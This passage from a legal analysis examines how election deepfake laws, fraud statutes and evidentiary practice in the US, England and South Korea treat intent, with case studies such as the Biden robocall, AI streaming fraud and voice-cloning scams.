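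A speech law may need a mental element to be constitutional, but having one may not be enough to save it. The state had argued that falsehoods meant to deceive voters do real harm. Mendez replied that an intent to deceive is not enough, relying on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. States can punish some lies, such as defamation and fraud, because they cause specific harm. A fraud claim, for example, requires a victim who relied on the lie and lost something as a result. California's law, by contrast, covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and allowed anyone who received it to sue.

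Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the fake Biden robocalls in New Hampshire, but he objected to how much speech the law restricted. He suggested that the state could limit the law to falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters, or to checkable claims about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates harmed by a falsehood to sue. He noted that tools such as X's crowd-sourced Community Notes already flag misleading posts, and held that California had not shown that answering deepfakes with more speech would fail.

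The law let satirists publish a realistic fake if it carried a notice in large type, but Mendez found that the notice would often fill the whole screen and "would kill the joke". He also held the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it will harm her. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video.

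A companion law, AB 2655, required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near elections. Mendez struck it down too, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He based that decision on Section 230 and did not rule on the free-speech arguments, according to The Washington Stand.

Hawaii's legislature instead required recklessness about the fake's effect. Act 191 prohibited recklessly distributing a deceptive political advertisement "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's chances or changing how people voted. Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down in a suit by O'Brien and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website. In passages reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), Park held that the standard left speakers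 to guess at the risk and officials to apply their own political judgement.

Hawaii's standard is flawed because it applies recklessness to a statement's effect on votes. *Sullivan* applies recklessness to whether the statement is false. A speaker can check that before speaking, but can't check whether a joke will cost the governor votes. Anyone who campaigns also deliberately takes the risk of changing votes, so almost every political advertiser would meet the standard.

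Park treated counter-speech much as Mendez had, but examined the evidence in more detail. The state's expert thought that deepfakes spread too fast and stay in people's minds too firmly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces its spread. Both experts agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help, though the state's expert warned that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that efficiency does not justify restricting speech.

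In each case the state had to show that alternatives to a ban would fail, and the judge found its evidence insufficient. The rulings therefore don't prove that counter-speech works as well as a ban, and a correction is less useful when a fake appears on the eve of a vote. Minnesota weakened its evidence that the alternatives would fail when one of its two experts, Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, and Provinzino struck out his declaration.

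Montana's case involved printed mailers from Accountability in State Government, a political committee. Some used real photographs of candidates, altered to show them with pride flags and buttons, and accused them of pushing a "woke agenda", according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*. Another criticised a candidate's support for a higher fuel tax by showing the candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Voters could easily mistake the pride flag pictures for real photographs, but not the gas pump picture. Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's campaign regulator began to investigate.

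Montana's law required a disclaimer on AI-generated content in roughly the last two months before an election if a person used it with "intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, or otherwise to deceive a voter, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains. Its main sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* that it "just requires disclosure". Just before the hearing, the regulator said he would dismiss the complaints. The committee's lawyers announced this under the headline *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* and suggested he was trying to avoid a ruling.

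Judge Susan Watters ruled anyway on 16 September 2026. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, and was not narrow enough to survive strict scrutiny. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order let the committee run its planned general election advertisements. The order protected only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else.

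An intent clause can make a law look biased. Mendez criticised California for punishing fakes that hurt a candidate while permitting fakes that flatter one. Montana's "intent to injure" wording is open to the same criticism. Minnesota partly avoids it, because "influence the result" also covers flattering fakes, but nearly everyone who takes part in politics would meet that intent requirement.

### The Biden robocall

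Mendez had suggested that states could punish falsehoods about how voting works, and New Hampshire prosecutors had a case close to that description. Two days before the state's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice telling them to "save your vote for the November election". Steven Kramer, a political consultant, admitted ordering the call and paying a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording (Ramer 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*), so neither his role nor the fakery was in dispute. He also disguised the number so that the calls seemed to come from a prominent local Democrat, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

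Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one. The suppression law covers a person who knowingly attempts to deter others from voting with deceptive or misleading information. Prosecutors said the message implied that anyone who voted in the primary would lose the right to vote in November.

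Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI in politics, and called it "my one good deed this year". His other defences did not concern his state of mind. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its early place in the primary calendar, and he argued that this made the vote a meaningless straw poll to which the suppression law did not apply. On the impersonation counts, the defence said that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. Biden was not on the ballot but won through write-in votes.

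In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so we don't know whether the jurors believed his claim that he meant the message as a warning, accepted a legal argument, or had some other doubt. Legally, that claim was about motive. Someone who knows that his message will keep people from voting is knowingly deterring them, even if he means it as a warning.

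The same story would be a stronger defence under Minnesota's law, because prosecutors would have to prove that he meant to injure a candidate or influence the election result. If he wanted only to expose the danger of AI, he meant neither. Jurors might not believe him, but he would be denying an element of the crime. He would not have that argument under a law that required only a knowing attempt to mislead people about voting.

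The acquittal did not cancel a $6 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on Kramer in September 2024. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. Lingo Telecom, the company that transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million. Kramer's fine also required a finding of intent, because federal law forbids callers to falsify their number with intent to defraud or cause harm. But the commission needed to meet only the civil standard of proof and did not have to persuade a jury. It could also focus on the disguised phone number, which is harder to present as a public service than the fake voice.

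### South Korea's ban

South Korea now largely disregards the maker's intent when regulating election deepfakes. Since January 2024, its Public Official Election Act has banned making, editing, distributing or posting AI-generated audio, images or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote, if the material is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $38,000).

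Prosecutors don't have to prove that the maker wanted to deceive anyone, that the content was damaging, or that the person shown objected. Even a candidate who releases a realistic AI avatar of himself during the 90-day period breaks the law. Labeling a fake makes it lawful only before that period begins.

The ban still has a mental element. The material has to be for campaigning, and the country's general excuse for ignorance of the facts applies here as it does to possessing sexual deepfakes. A voter who shares a fake because he thinks it is real should therefore escape conviction. But a campaigner who posts a clearly labelled, realistic parody during the 90 days could be guilty, because neither labelling it as fake nor meaning it as a joke is a defence.

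South Korea's ban avoids some of the problems that defeated the American laws, because it applies equally to flattering and hostile fakes and does not require anyone to predict whether a video will hurt a candidate. It does this by banning more speech, including honest satire and what candidates publish about themselves. An American court applying the reasoning of Mendez or Park would almost certainly strike it down.

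## Fraud with cloned voices, faces and automated messages

Fraud is easier for the law to deal with than election deepfakes because fraudsters have an aim that no honest speaker shares, such as cloning a young man's voice to trick his grandmother out of her savings. Makers of election deepfakes want to sway voters, but so do satirists and campaigners. Courts settled what a fraudster must know and intend long before voice cloning existed, and their definitions don't depend on how he tells the lie, so legislators have had little reason to change the mental element of fraud.

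### What a fraudster must know and intend

The main American offence is wire fraud, which covers schemes that use a phone line or the internet. Prosecutors must prove a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, an intent to defraud, and a material falsehood, meaning one that could influence the victim's decision. The scheme doesn't have to succeed, and the fraudster doesn't have to want to leave the victim poorer. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had lied about his suppliers to win painting work in Philadelphia, although the state got the painting it paid for.

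Someone who honestly believes what he says has no intent to defraud, however gullible he is. But many federal courts accept "reckless indifference" to the truth in place of knowledge that a statement is false. Suppose a marketer earns commission by posting a video in which a famous investor recommends a trading site. If he suspects that the video is a deepfake and posts it without caring whether it is, a jury can convict him.

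In England the *Fraud Act 2006* punishes a person who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to gain by it or to expose someone else to loss. A representation is false if it is untrue or misleading and the person knows that it "is, or might be". This definition covers a marketer who only suspects that a representation is untrue or misleading. The maximum sentence is ten years.

The test for dishonesty comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a civil case about the poker player Phil Ivey. He had won about £7.7 million from a London casino by persuading the croupier to turn certain cards around, so that he could recognise them from tiny flaws in the pattern on their backs. He sincerely regarded this as legitimate gamesmanship, but the UK Supreme Court ruled against him. Under its test, a court first establishes what the person actually knew or believed about the facts, then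 decides whether his conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. He need not have seen it as dishonest himself. Under the older criminal test, jurors also had to be sure he realised that other people would see it that way. A scam caller therefore has no defence if he merely thinks that robbing rich foreigners is fair, but he does have one if he truly believed he was working for a bank.

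Automating a fraud rarely makes intent harder to prove. A man who sets a chatbot to message 50,000 strangers with a false story intends to defraud whoever replies, and prosecutors don't have to show that he knew any victim's name. The Fraud Act also covers lies submitted to a "system or device", with or without human intervention, so a defendant in England can't avoid liability by showing that he deceived only a computer.

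Neither country's fraud offence covers impersonation for every purpose, because wire fraud protects only money and property, and the Fraud Act defines gain and loss in the same terms. The sponsors of the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, cite calls in July 2025 that imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The callers apparently wanted sensitive information and access to accounts. The separate offence of impersonating a federal official fits such calls better, but a stranger who clones a private person's voice to learn a secret may commit neither offence.

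### Who is guilty along the chain

Suppose an organiser rents a voice-cloning service and hires a caller to ring elderly people in their grandsons' voices, claiming to have been arrested and to need bail. The victims send the money to the account of a money mule, who passes it on for a fee. People running grandparent scams split up the work long before voice cloning was cheap. Valley News (2025) described one scam in which dozens of people played parts such as bail bondsman and lawyer.

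| Person | US prosecutors must prove | English prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Intent to defraud | Dishonesty, and intent to gain or cause loss |
| Seller of the cloning service | Knowledge of the scam and intent to join or help it | Knowledge that the tool is made for fraud, or intent that someone use it for fraud |
| Caller | Intent to defraud, and at least reckless indifference to the truth | Dishonesty, awareness that the story might be untrue, and intent to gain or cause loss |
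| Money mule | Knowledge that the money came from some serious crime, and usually that the transfer was meant to hide it | Suspicion that the money came from crime |

The organiser never speaks to a victim, but the US wire fraud statute covers anyone who "causes" a fraudulent message to be sent, and English law treats a person who procures a crime like the person who carries it out. Once police have found the organiser, his intent is rarely in doubt. A judge who sentenced Zanetti, a Canadian, to more than fifteen and a half years for leading a grandparent scam noted his "perfect knowledge" of its parts, according to the Justice Department. Dave Leblanc, a Florida man who took part in a grandparent scam, was sentenced to 37 months, Valley News reported.

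A caller who uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's grandson knows he is deceiving the victim, so his lawyer will more likely dispute how much of the scheme he is responsible for. Under US law, a conspirator must know the plan's essential aim, but not every member or detail. He is also liable for crimes by other members that he could reasonably have foreseen.

Automation can replace the caller with a technician who keeps the dialling software running and never hears a call. Prosecutors would then need to show that he knew what the software was for, though wilful blindness may substitute for proof of that knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case whose test criminal courts have since adopted, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A technician who strongly suspects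 a scam and arranges never to receive the recordings meets that test. One who never wonders about the calls is at most negligent, which is not enough for fraud.

In England, section 7 of the *Fraud Act 2006* closely fits the seller of the cloning service. It covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers an article, either knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for fraud or intending it for that use. Articles include programs and data. The explanatory notes give the example of someone who makes devices that cause electricity meters to under-record. A cloning service that comes with a ready-made script about a jailed grandson would be a modern equivalent. Because an offer is enough, prosecutors don't have to prove that any customer went on to defraud anyone.

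A company that sells a general voice-cloning tool has not designed it for fraud, and knowing that some customers are fraudsters is not the same as intending them to commit fraud. If its manager believes that a particular customer will use the tool in a scam and sells it to them anyway, prosecutors could use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which makes it a crime to assist an offence while believing it will be committed.

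The Fraud Act also makes it an offence to have an article for use in fraud, punishable by up to five years in prison. A file containing the grandson's cloned voice could be such an article, so police could act before anyone makes a call. They would still have to prove that its owner intended it for use in a fraud, and a student who cloned a friend's voice as a prank would not have that intent.

US federal law has no general offence like section 7, so prosecutors usually have to show that the seller joined the fraud or helped it on purpose. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to the operators of illegal stills were not conspirators merely because they knew what the buyers did with them. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a wholesaler that had for years sold a small-town doctor enormous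 amounts of morphine at a discount. The volume and the continuing relationship showed that the company wanted the illegal trade to prosper.

The case of a list broker named Murray shows how this works for a supplier to phone scammers. According to a Justice Department announcement reposted on the blog 100percentbronx (2026), he sent Jamaican scammers at least 22,000 lists with the details of more than seven million elderly Americans and earned over $5.2 million. His pseudonym was so well known in Jamaica that it appeared in a song lyric. In January 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. A seller of cloned voices with the same customers and steady income would find it just as hard to claim to be an ordinary merchant.

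The money mule, who moves the proceeds, often knows the least about the fraud. American money-laundering law requires that the mule knew the money came from some kind of serious crime, but not which kind. The usual charge also requires proof that the mule knew the transfer was designed to hide where the money came from or who controlled it. In 2026 an Arizona jury convicted Seales, a New York man, of conspiring to launder money from scams on elderly people, according to the Justice Department (2026). The fraudsters had told some victims that moving their savings would "protect" them.

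English prosecutors have less to prove. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a mule is guilty if he suspects that the money comes from crime, and the suspicion need only be more than fanciful. Suspicion is not enough for conspiracy, which requires intention or knowledge. In *R v Saik* (2006), the House of Lords quashed the conspiracy conviction of a London money-changer who had admitted only to suspicion. An English prosecutor should therefore charge a mule who only suspected with the laundering itself. A man who moves money for an online girlfriend and completely believes her story is innocent in both countries.

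### Evidence of intent in two AI frauds

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to make songs and automated accounts to stream them. Streaming platforms pay royalties out of a shared pool, so the fake streams took money from other musicians. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), lays out the evidence that he knew this was dishonest.

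In an October 2017 email to himself, Smith calculated what the scheme could earn. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts running 20 fake listeners each, or 1,040 in all. Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays. At half a cent per play, he expected $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. He told one helper to "Make up names and addresses" for the accounts.

Smith needed many songs because a billion plays of one song would attract attention, but the same number spread over tens of thousands of songs might not. In December 2018 he wrote that he needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around anti-fraud policies. The chief executive of an AI music company eventually supplied hundreds of thousands, and Smith gave them invented titles such as "Zygotic Washstands". When a distributor accused him of streaming abuse, he replied that there was "absolutely" no fraud.

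Generating the songs was legal. Smith's lie was that people were listening to them, and his emails and denials would have shown his intent just as well if he had written every song himself. The ease of generating content with AI causes fewer problems for fraud law than for the law on fake nudes, mainly because a fraudster has to collect the money, and arranging payment leaves evidence of his aim. The few seconds of typing needed to make a fake nude may leave little evidence of why someone made it.

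The indictment also treats the music company's unnamed chief executive as a co-conspirator. His company's contract gave it $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater, and he emailed Smith that the product was "instant music" and not really music. Taking a share of the proceeds would count against a supplier under *Direct Sales*, though an honest music company might also agree to royalties. It would matter more to a jury whether he knew that the listeners were fake.

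Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and in October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Because he pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the emails. The charge carried at most five years, and he agreed to give up $8 million, The Washington Times reported. Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. They argued that he had known from the start that he was doing wrong and had lied when platforms questioned him, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). His lawyers said that the scheme had barely affected other musicians and that the publicity was deterrent enough.

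The other case did involve a cloned voice. The Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026) describes how David Sanchez persuaded the organisers of a cryptocurrency project that the online streamer N3ON had agreed to promote it. Sanchez opened accounts that looked like N3ON's, signed agreements in N3ON's name, posed as his representative and sent a recording that used AI to imitate his voice. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, and Sanchez converted much of it into dollars through transactions meant to hide its source. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft and was sentenced to 47 months in prison on 24 November 2026. The false accounts and the way he moved the money would have shown an intent to defraud even without the recording.

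### Real identities and invented ones

Sanchez took about $260,000 and got 47 months, while Smith took millions and got 18 months. Judges consider many things in sentencing, but one difference is that Sanchez stole a real person's identity, while Smith's fake listeners often had made-up names. Aggravated identity theft carries a fixed two years on top of any other sentence, which accounts for about half of Sanchez's term.

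The offence applies to anyone who, during certain other crimes, knowingly uses "a means of identification of another person" without lawful authority. The Supreme Court considered how far "knowingly" extends in *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009). Ignacio Flores-Figueroa had given his employer forged cards with his own name and other people's identity numbers. He said he hadn't known that the numbers belonged to anyone. The government argued that it needed to prove only that he knew the cards weren't his, but the Court unanimously held that it had to prove he knew the numbers belonged to a real person.

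The government had warned that such knowledge would be hard to prove. The Court replied that it is usually easy to prove in classic identity theft, such as when someone goes through another person's rubbish to find bank details. Proof is similarly easy when someone clones a known voice. Sanchez could hardly claim that he thought N3ON was imaginary, since the fraud depended on the streamer's fame. A scammer who copies a grandson's voice from his social media clips also knows that the grandson exists. Three men accused of imitating chief executives and lawyers on calls to steal about $129 million face the same charge, ABC News reported in *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Each faces two counts of aggravated identity theft among seven charges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). They were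 awaiting extradition from Spain and the United Kingdom in November, and prosecutors have yet to prove the charges.

A scammer who invents a woman for a romance fraud, with a generated face and voice, has used nobody's identity. If her name and face happen to match a real woman's, he still isn't guilty of aggravated identity theft, because he didn't know the identity was a real person's. He may also pick a voice from a software menu without knowing that it is a recording of a real actress. Prosecutors might argue that he was wilfully blind, but few people suspect that they are stealing a voice when they pick it from a menu.

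A grandparent scam may or may not be aggravated identity theft, depending on the voice the caller uses. Congress counted a "voice print" as a means of identification, so a copy of the grandson's own voice probably qualifies. A caller who uses a generic young man's voice and says only "Grandma, it's me" has a much better argument that he used no particular person's identity. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court also required that the misuse of the identity be at the heart of the crime. It plainly is when the victim pays because of who she thinks is calling.

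The grandmother loses as much whether the scammer uses a real person's identity or invents one, so the extra two years make sense only as a penalty for the wrong to the grandson, who may have to explain to his family and his bank what someone did in his name. On that reasoning, the *Flores-Figueroa* rule is right for generated identities too, because an invented person can't be wronged. A scammer who invents an identity still faces up to 20 years for wire fraud.

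### Duties on companies

A prosecutor who wants to convict a company of fraud normally has to show that someone senior enough had the guilty mind. The UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, which has applied to large organisations since 1 September 2025, doesn't require this. The Home Office's official guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), explains that an organisation is guilty if an "associated person" commits fraud intending to benefit it or, in some circumstances, its clients. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else providing services on the organisation's behalf. Prosecutors don't have to show that a director ordered the fraud or knew of it.

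Suppose an insurance salesman clones customers' voices to fake their recorded consent to policies they never bought. He does it for the commission, but he earns that only if the insurer makes the sale, so a court can infer that he also meant to benefit the insurer. The insurer is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. Even strict compliance with the guidance on these procedures does not guarantee a defence.

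The offence is therefore close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. It still depends on a person with a guilty mind, because prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the salesman committed fraud, whether or not they charge him. If the insurer's AI sales agent misled customers without anyone intending it, there would be no fraud, so the company would not be guilty of failing to prevent it.

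The offence covers only organisations that meet at least two of three thresholds: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. That excludes most start-ups that sell voice-cloning tools. Even a large seller would rarely be liable for its users' scams, since a customer doesn't provide services on its behalf. The list of frauds that trigger the offence also omits section 7, though helping someone commit a listed fraud does count. A company that loses money to a deepfake of its chief executive is a victim and commits no offence. The law will mainly affect how legitimate businesses supervise their own people, and will have little effect on a gang running a grandparent scam.

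The US Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer-protection law. Its impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids anyone to pose falsely as a business or government body, or to claim a false connection with one, in a way that matters to consumers. The rule has no intent requirement, so the commission can ask a court to stop the impersonation and return victims' money without proving the impersonator's state of mind. To obtain civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, it must show that the defendant knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied he knew, that a rule prohibited the conduct.

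Dropping the intent requirement makes sense here because an honest business seldom poses as someone else by accident, and one that does loses only money it should not have received. As adopted, the rule covered impersonation of companies and governments but not of private individuals, so it would apply to a scammer who cloned a chief executive's voice but not to one who cloned a grandson's. In February 2024 the commission proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals, and to suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their product would be used for illegal impersonation.

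### Higher penalties for using AI

Some legislators want heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act in November 2025, after a 2024 version lapsed. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* describes a concern in Washington that older fraud laws no longer match the speed and reach of AI scams. Dunn argued that the law must keep up with the technology.

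The bill would leave the mental element of fraud unchanged and change the punishment less than its supporters suggest. *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says the bill would raise the maximum fines and prison terms. The bill would raise fines, in some cases to $2 million, but its maximum prison terms of 20 years for AI-assisted wire fraud and 30 years for AI-assisted bank fraud match the ordinary maximums today. A defendant who used AI in a wire fraud affecting a bank could even argue that the new 20-year limit replaced the existing 30-year one.

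The larger objection is that such laws base the penalty on the tool used rather than the harm done. A pensioner who loses $9,000 to a skilled human mimic is no better off than one who loses it to software. The bill applies to any fraud committed "with the assistance of artificial intelligence", without requiring that AI made the lie more convincing or that the fraudster knew he was using it. A fraudster who ran a phishing email through a grammar checker could therefore face the higher fine, which would not apply to someone who imitated a voice without AI.

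Supporters can reply that AI lets one person deceive thousands, and that a law may reasonably punish a more dangerous method more severely, as it does when a robber carries a gun. But a gun puts the victim's life at risk whether or not the robber gets any money, whereas a cloned voice does its damage mainly through the fraud itself. American sentencing guidelines already increase the recommended term for larger losses, more victims and sophisticated methods. A scammer who uses AI to reach thousands of people will usually face a longer sentence without any new law, while one whose use of AI made no difference won't face a longer sentence for it.

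## Proving who made it and that it is fake

Before a court can consider a defendant's intent, police have to find him, and prosecutors usually have to prove that the item is fake. If they fail at either step, it makes no difference whether the law requires purpose, recklessness or no mental element at all. In fraud cases, investigators can follow the payment, but someone who posts a fake nude or a fake campaign speech may not collect any money.

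### From the file to a person

A Maryland case shows how much work it can take to prove who made a deepfake and that it is fake. In January 2024, a recording spread online of a high school principal near Baltimore seeming to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Someone had emailed it to teachers from an anonymous Gmail account. According to the Associated Press, detectives linked the account to the school's athletic director, whose contract the principal had talked about not renewing. The school's network records showed that he had looked for AI tools, and forensic experts found traces of AI generation in the recording. In 2025, the athletic director was sentenced to four months in jail after a plea in which he conceded the strength of the evidence without admitting guilt.

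Investigators in such cases try to connect the file to an account, the account to an internet address, the address to a device, and the device to whoever was using it, and they can fail at any of these steps.

The file may carry metadata, information about when and how software made it. Several popular programs for running Stable Diffusion at home write the user's prompt and settings into every image by default. An examiner with the same model can often use that information to reproduce the picture almost exactly. But large social networks usually strip metadata from uploads, and a screenshot does not copy it.

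The original photo can be a better clue to who made the deepfake. Jessica Guistolise told Minnesota legislators in February 2026 that a man she had trusted for over 20 years had made pornographic images of her from a family photo on her private Facebook account. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which defends the state's ban on nudification tools, quotes her testimony. A photo from a private account narrows the suspects to the people who could see it, whereas anyone could have copied a photo from a company website.

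To identify the person behind an account, police need records from the platform, and for a throwaway account those records may contain only a throwaway email address. The platform may also be slow to help, or refuse. Felicity reported that victims of Grok fakes say X left requests unanswered.

English police also have difficulty getting data from American platforms. Since October 2022, an agreement between the UK and the US has let British investigators order data directly from American companies, without a request through the US government that can take many months. The agreement covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Police can use it for indecent images of children, but the English offences of making and sharing fakes of adults have maximums of six months to two years. For those offences, police have to go through the US government or rely on the company's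 goodwill. The low sentences that came with Parliament's decision to drop the purpose requirement therefore make suspects harder to find, even though that decision made the offences easier to prove.

An internet address identifies a connection rather than a person. Mobile networks put many customers behind one address, so police also need the exact time and the port number, which websites don't always record. A virtual private network replaces the user's address with that of its own server, often in another country. Even a correct address leads only to the person who pays the bill. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film-piracy case, a US federal appeals court held that paying for the connection was not enough to support even a civil claim. The man who paid ran a care home, where residents and visitors could have used the connection.

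The device used to make the fake usually holds the strongest evidence, such as the original photo, the finished fake and an account that is still logged in. But police normally need a suspect before they can get a warrant to search a device. If a family shares the computer, or friends know the phone's passcode, a jury may doubt who was using the device. With a judge's permission, English police can order a suspect to hand over a password. Refusing carries up to two years in prison, four times the maximum for making the fake.

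A person who runs an open model on his own computer avoids most of this chain, because no company has an account for him or a log of what he typed. Police usually learn of him only if he sends the images to someone. Investigators found Steven Anderegg, whose prosecution led to the 2026 ruling on private possession, after Instagram reported what he had sent on the platform.

### How often police get that far

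Police forces in England and Wales record why they close a case. They use one code when they have identified no suspect and others when they have a suspect but face "evidential difficulties" or the victim no longer supports a prosecution. Lowering the mental element of an offence cannot help in cases where the police have identified no suspect.

The figures on intimate images don't clearly separate the groups, and they mostly concern genuine pictures. The BBC obtained police data on 1,160 reports from April to December 2015, the first months of the old law that required an intention to cause distress. Officers took no further action in 61% of cases, mainly citing a lack of evidence or victims who withdrew, and charged a suspect in 11%. The charity Refuge later collected figures from 24 forces for January 2019 to July 2022, and found that only about 4% of 13,860 recorded offences had led to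 a charge or summons. The same law was still in force, so its intent requirement probably explains some of the failures to charge, but the figures don't show how many.

American fraud figures have a different weakness because they depend on what victims noticed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of roughly $890 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. A victim who doesn't suspect that a voice was cloned will report an ordinary scam, while another may blame AI for a skilled mimic. The number of complaints also doesn't show how many offenders the police identified.

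Companies that host an image tool can do better, because they know which account asked for which picture. X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers in January 2026, partly so that it could trace people who abused them. By xAI's own count for 2026, up to July, it had suspended more than 50,000 accounts, and there had been more than 70,000 reports and at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports, but the ratio doesn't show what share of offenders police caught, because one person can open several accounts and cause many reports, investigations take months, and xAI may never hear of some arrests. The company also has an interest in showing that it polices its users.

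In the debate over Minnesota's nudification law, the state's lawyers wrote that more than half of victims do not know who their perpetrator is. They cite page 4 of written testimony that a Minnesota House committee received on 26 March 2026. Elsewhere they attribute the same page to a lawyer at RAINN, an American group that runs a national hotline for victims of sexual assault, so the claim appears to be RAINN's. The Minnesota Attorney General names no survey behind it. It is also unclear whether "victims" means people shown in fakes or victims of online sexual abuse in general.

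The three women who testified in person in February 2026 all knew the man who had made fakes of them and dozens of others. He was the best friend of one woman's husband. But victims who know who did it are more likely to testify at a hearing, and women who have never discovered the images can't report them in a survey. It is plausible that victims often know the offender, but this evidence is too weak to estimate how many offenders the law can reach.

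### Showing that the item is fake

Whether prosecutors have to prove that an item is fake depends on how the offence is written. England's sharing offence covers real and fake images alike. In a grandparent scam, the claim "I'm your grandson" is false whether it comes from a human mimic or a voice clone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has separate offences for authentic images and digital forgeries, with different conditions, so a prosecutor who is unsure which an image is may have to charge both. Election deepfake laws apply only if the item is fake.

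The best proof that an image is fake is the original photo. If the face, pose and background of a nude exactly match those in a clothed holiday photo, a jury can see without an expert that the nude is fake. The woman shown can also testify that she never posed for it, or point to a scar that the software left out.

People are poor at telling real media from fake without an original to compare. In a 2024 review of 56 studies with about 86,000 participants, Diel and colleagues found that people told real from fake correctly about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

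Detection software has done better in laboratories than on the material people share. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues collected deepfakes that circulated in 2024 and ran freely available detectors on them. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than they had on older test sets. Commercial products did better but fell short of human forensic specialists.

Even a good detector can mislead a court that doesn't know how common fakes are among the images tested. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. If police run it on 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake, it will flag 90 fakes and 45 real pictures, so a third of the flagged images are real. If half of the 1,000 are fake, only about one flagged image in nineteen is real. A detector's result can help police decide where to look, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to prove beyond reasonable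 doubt that an image is fake.

Under the C2PA provenance standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file. If someone alters the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. A valid record shows which device or program signed the image, but not who was holding the device or whether the scene in front of the camera was staged.

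The records also get lost easily. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and none kept the record intact. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a description they had to open. Signatures can also be wrong. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

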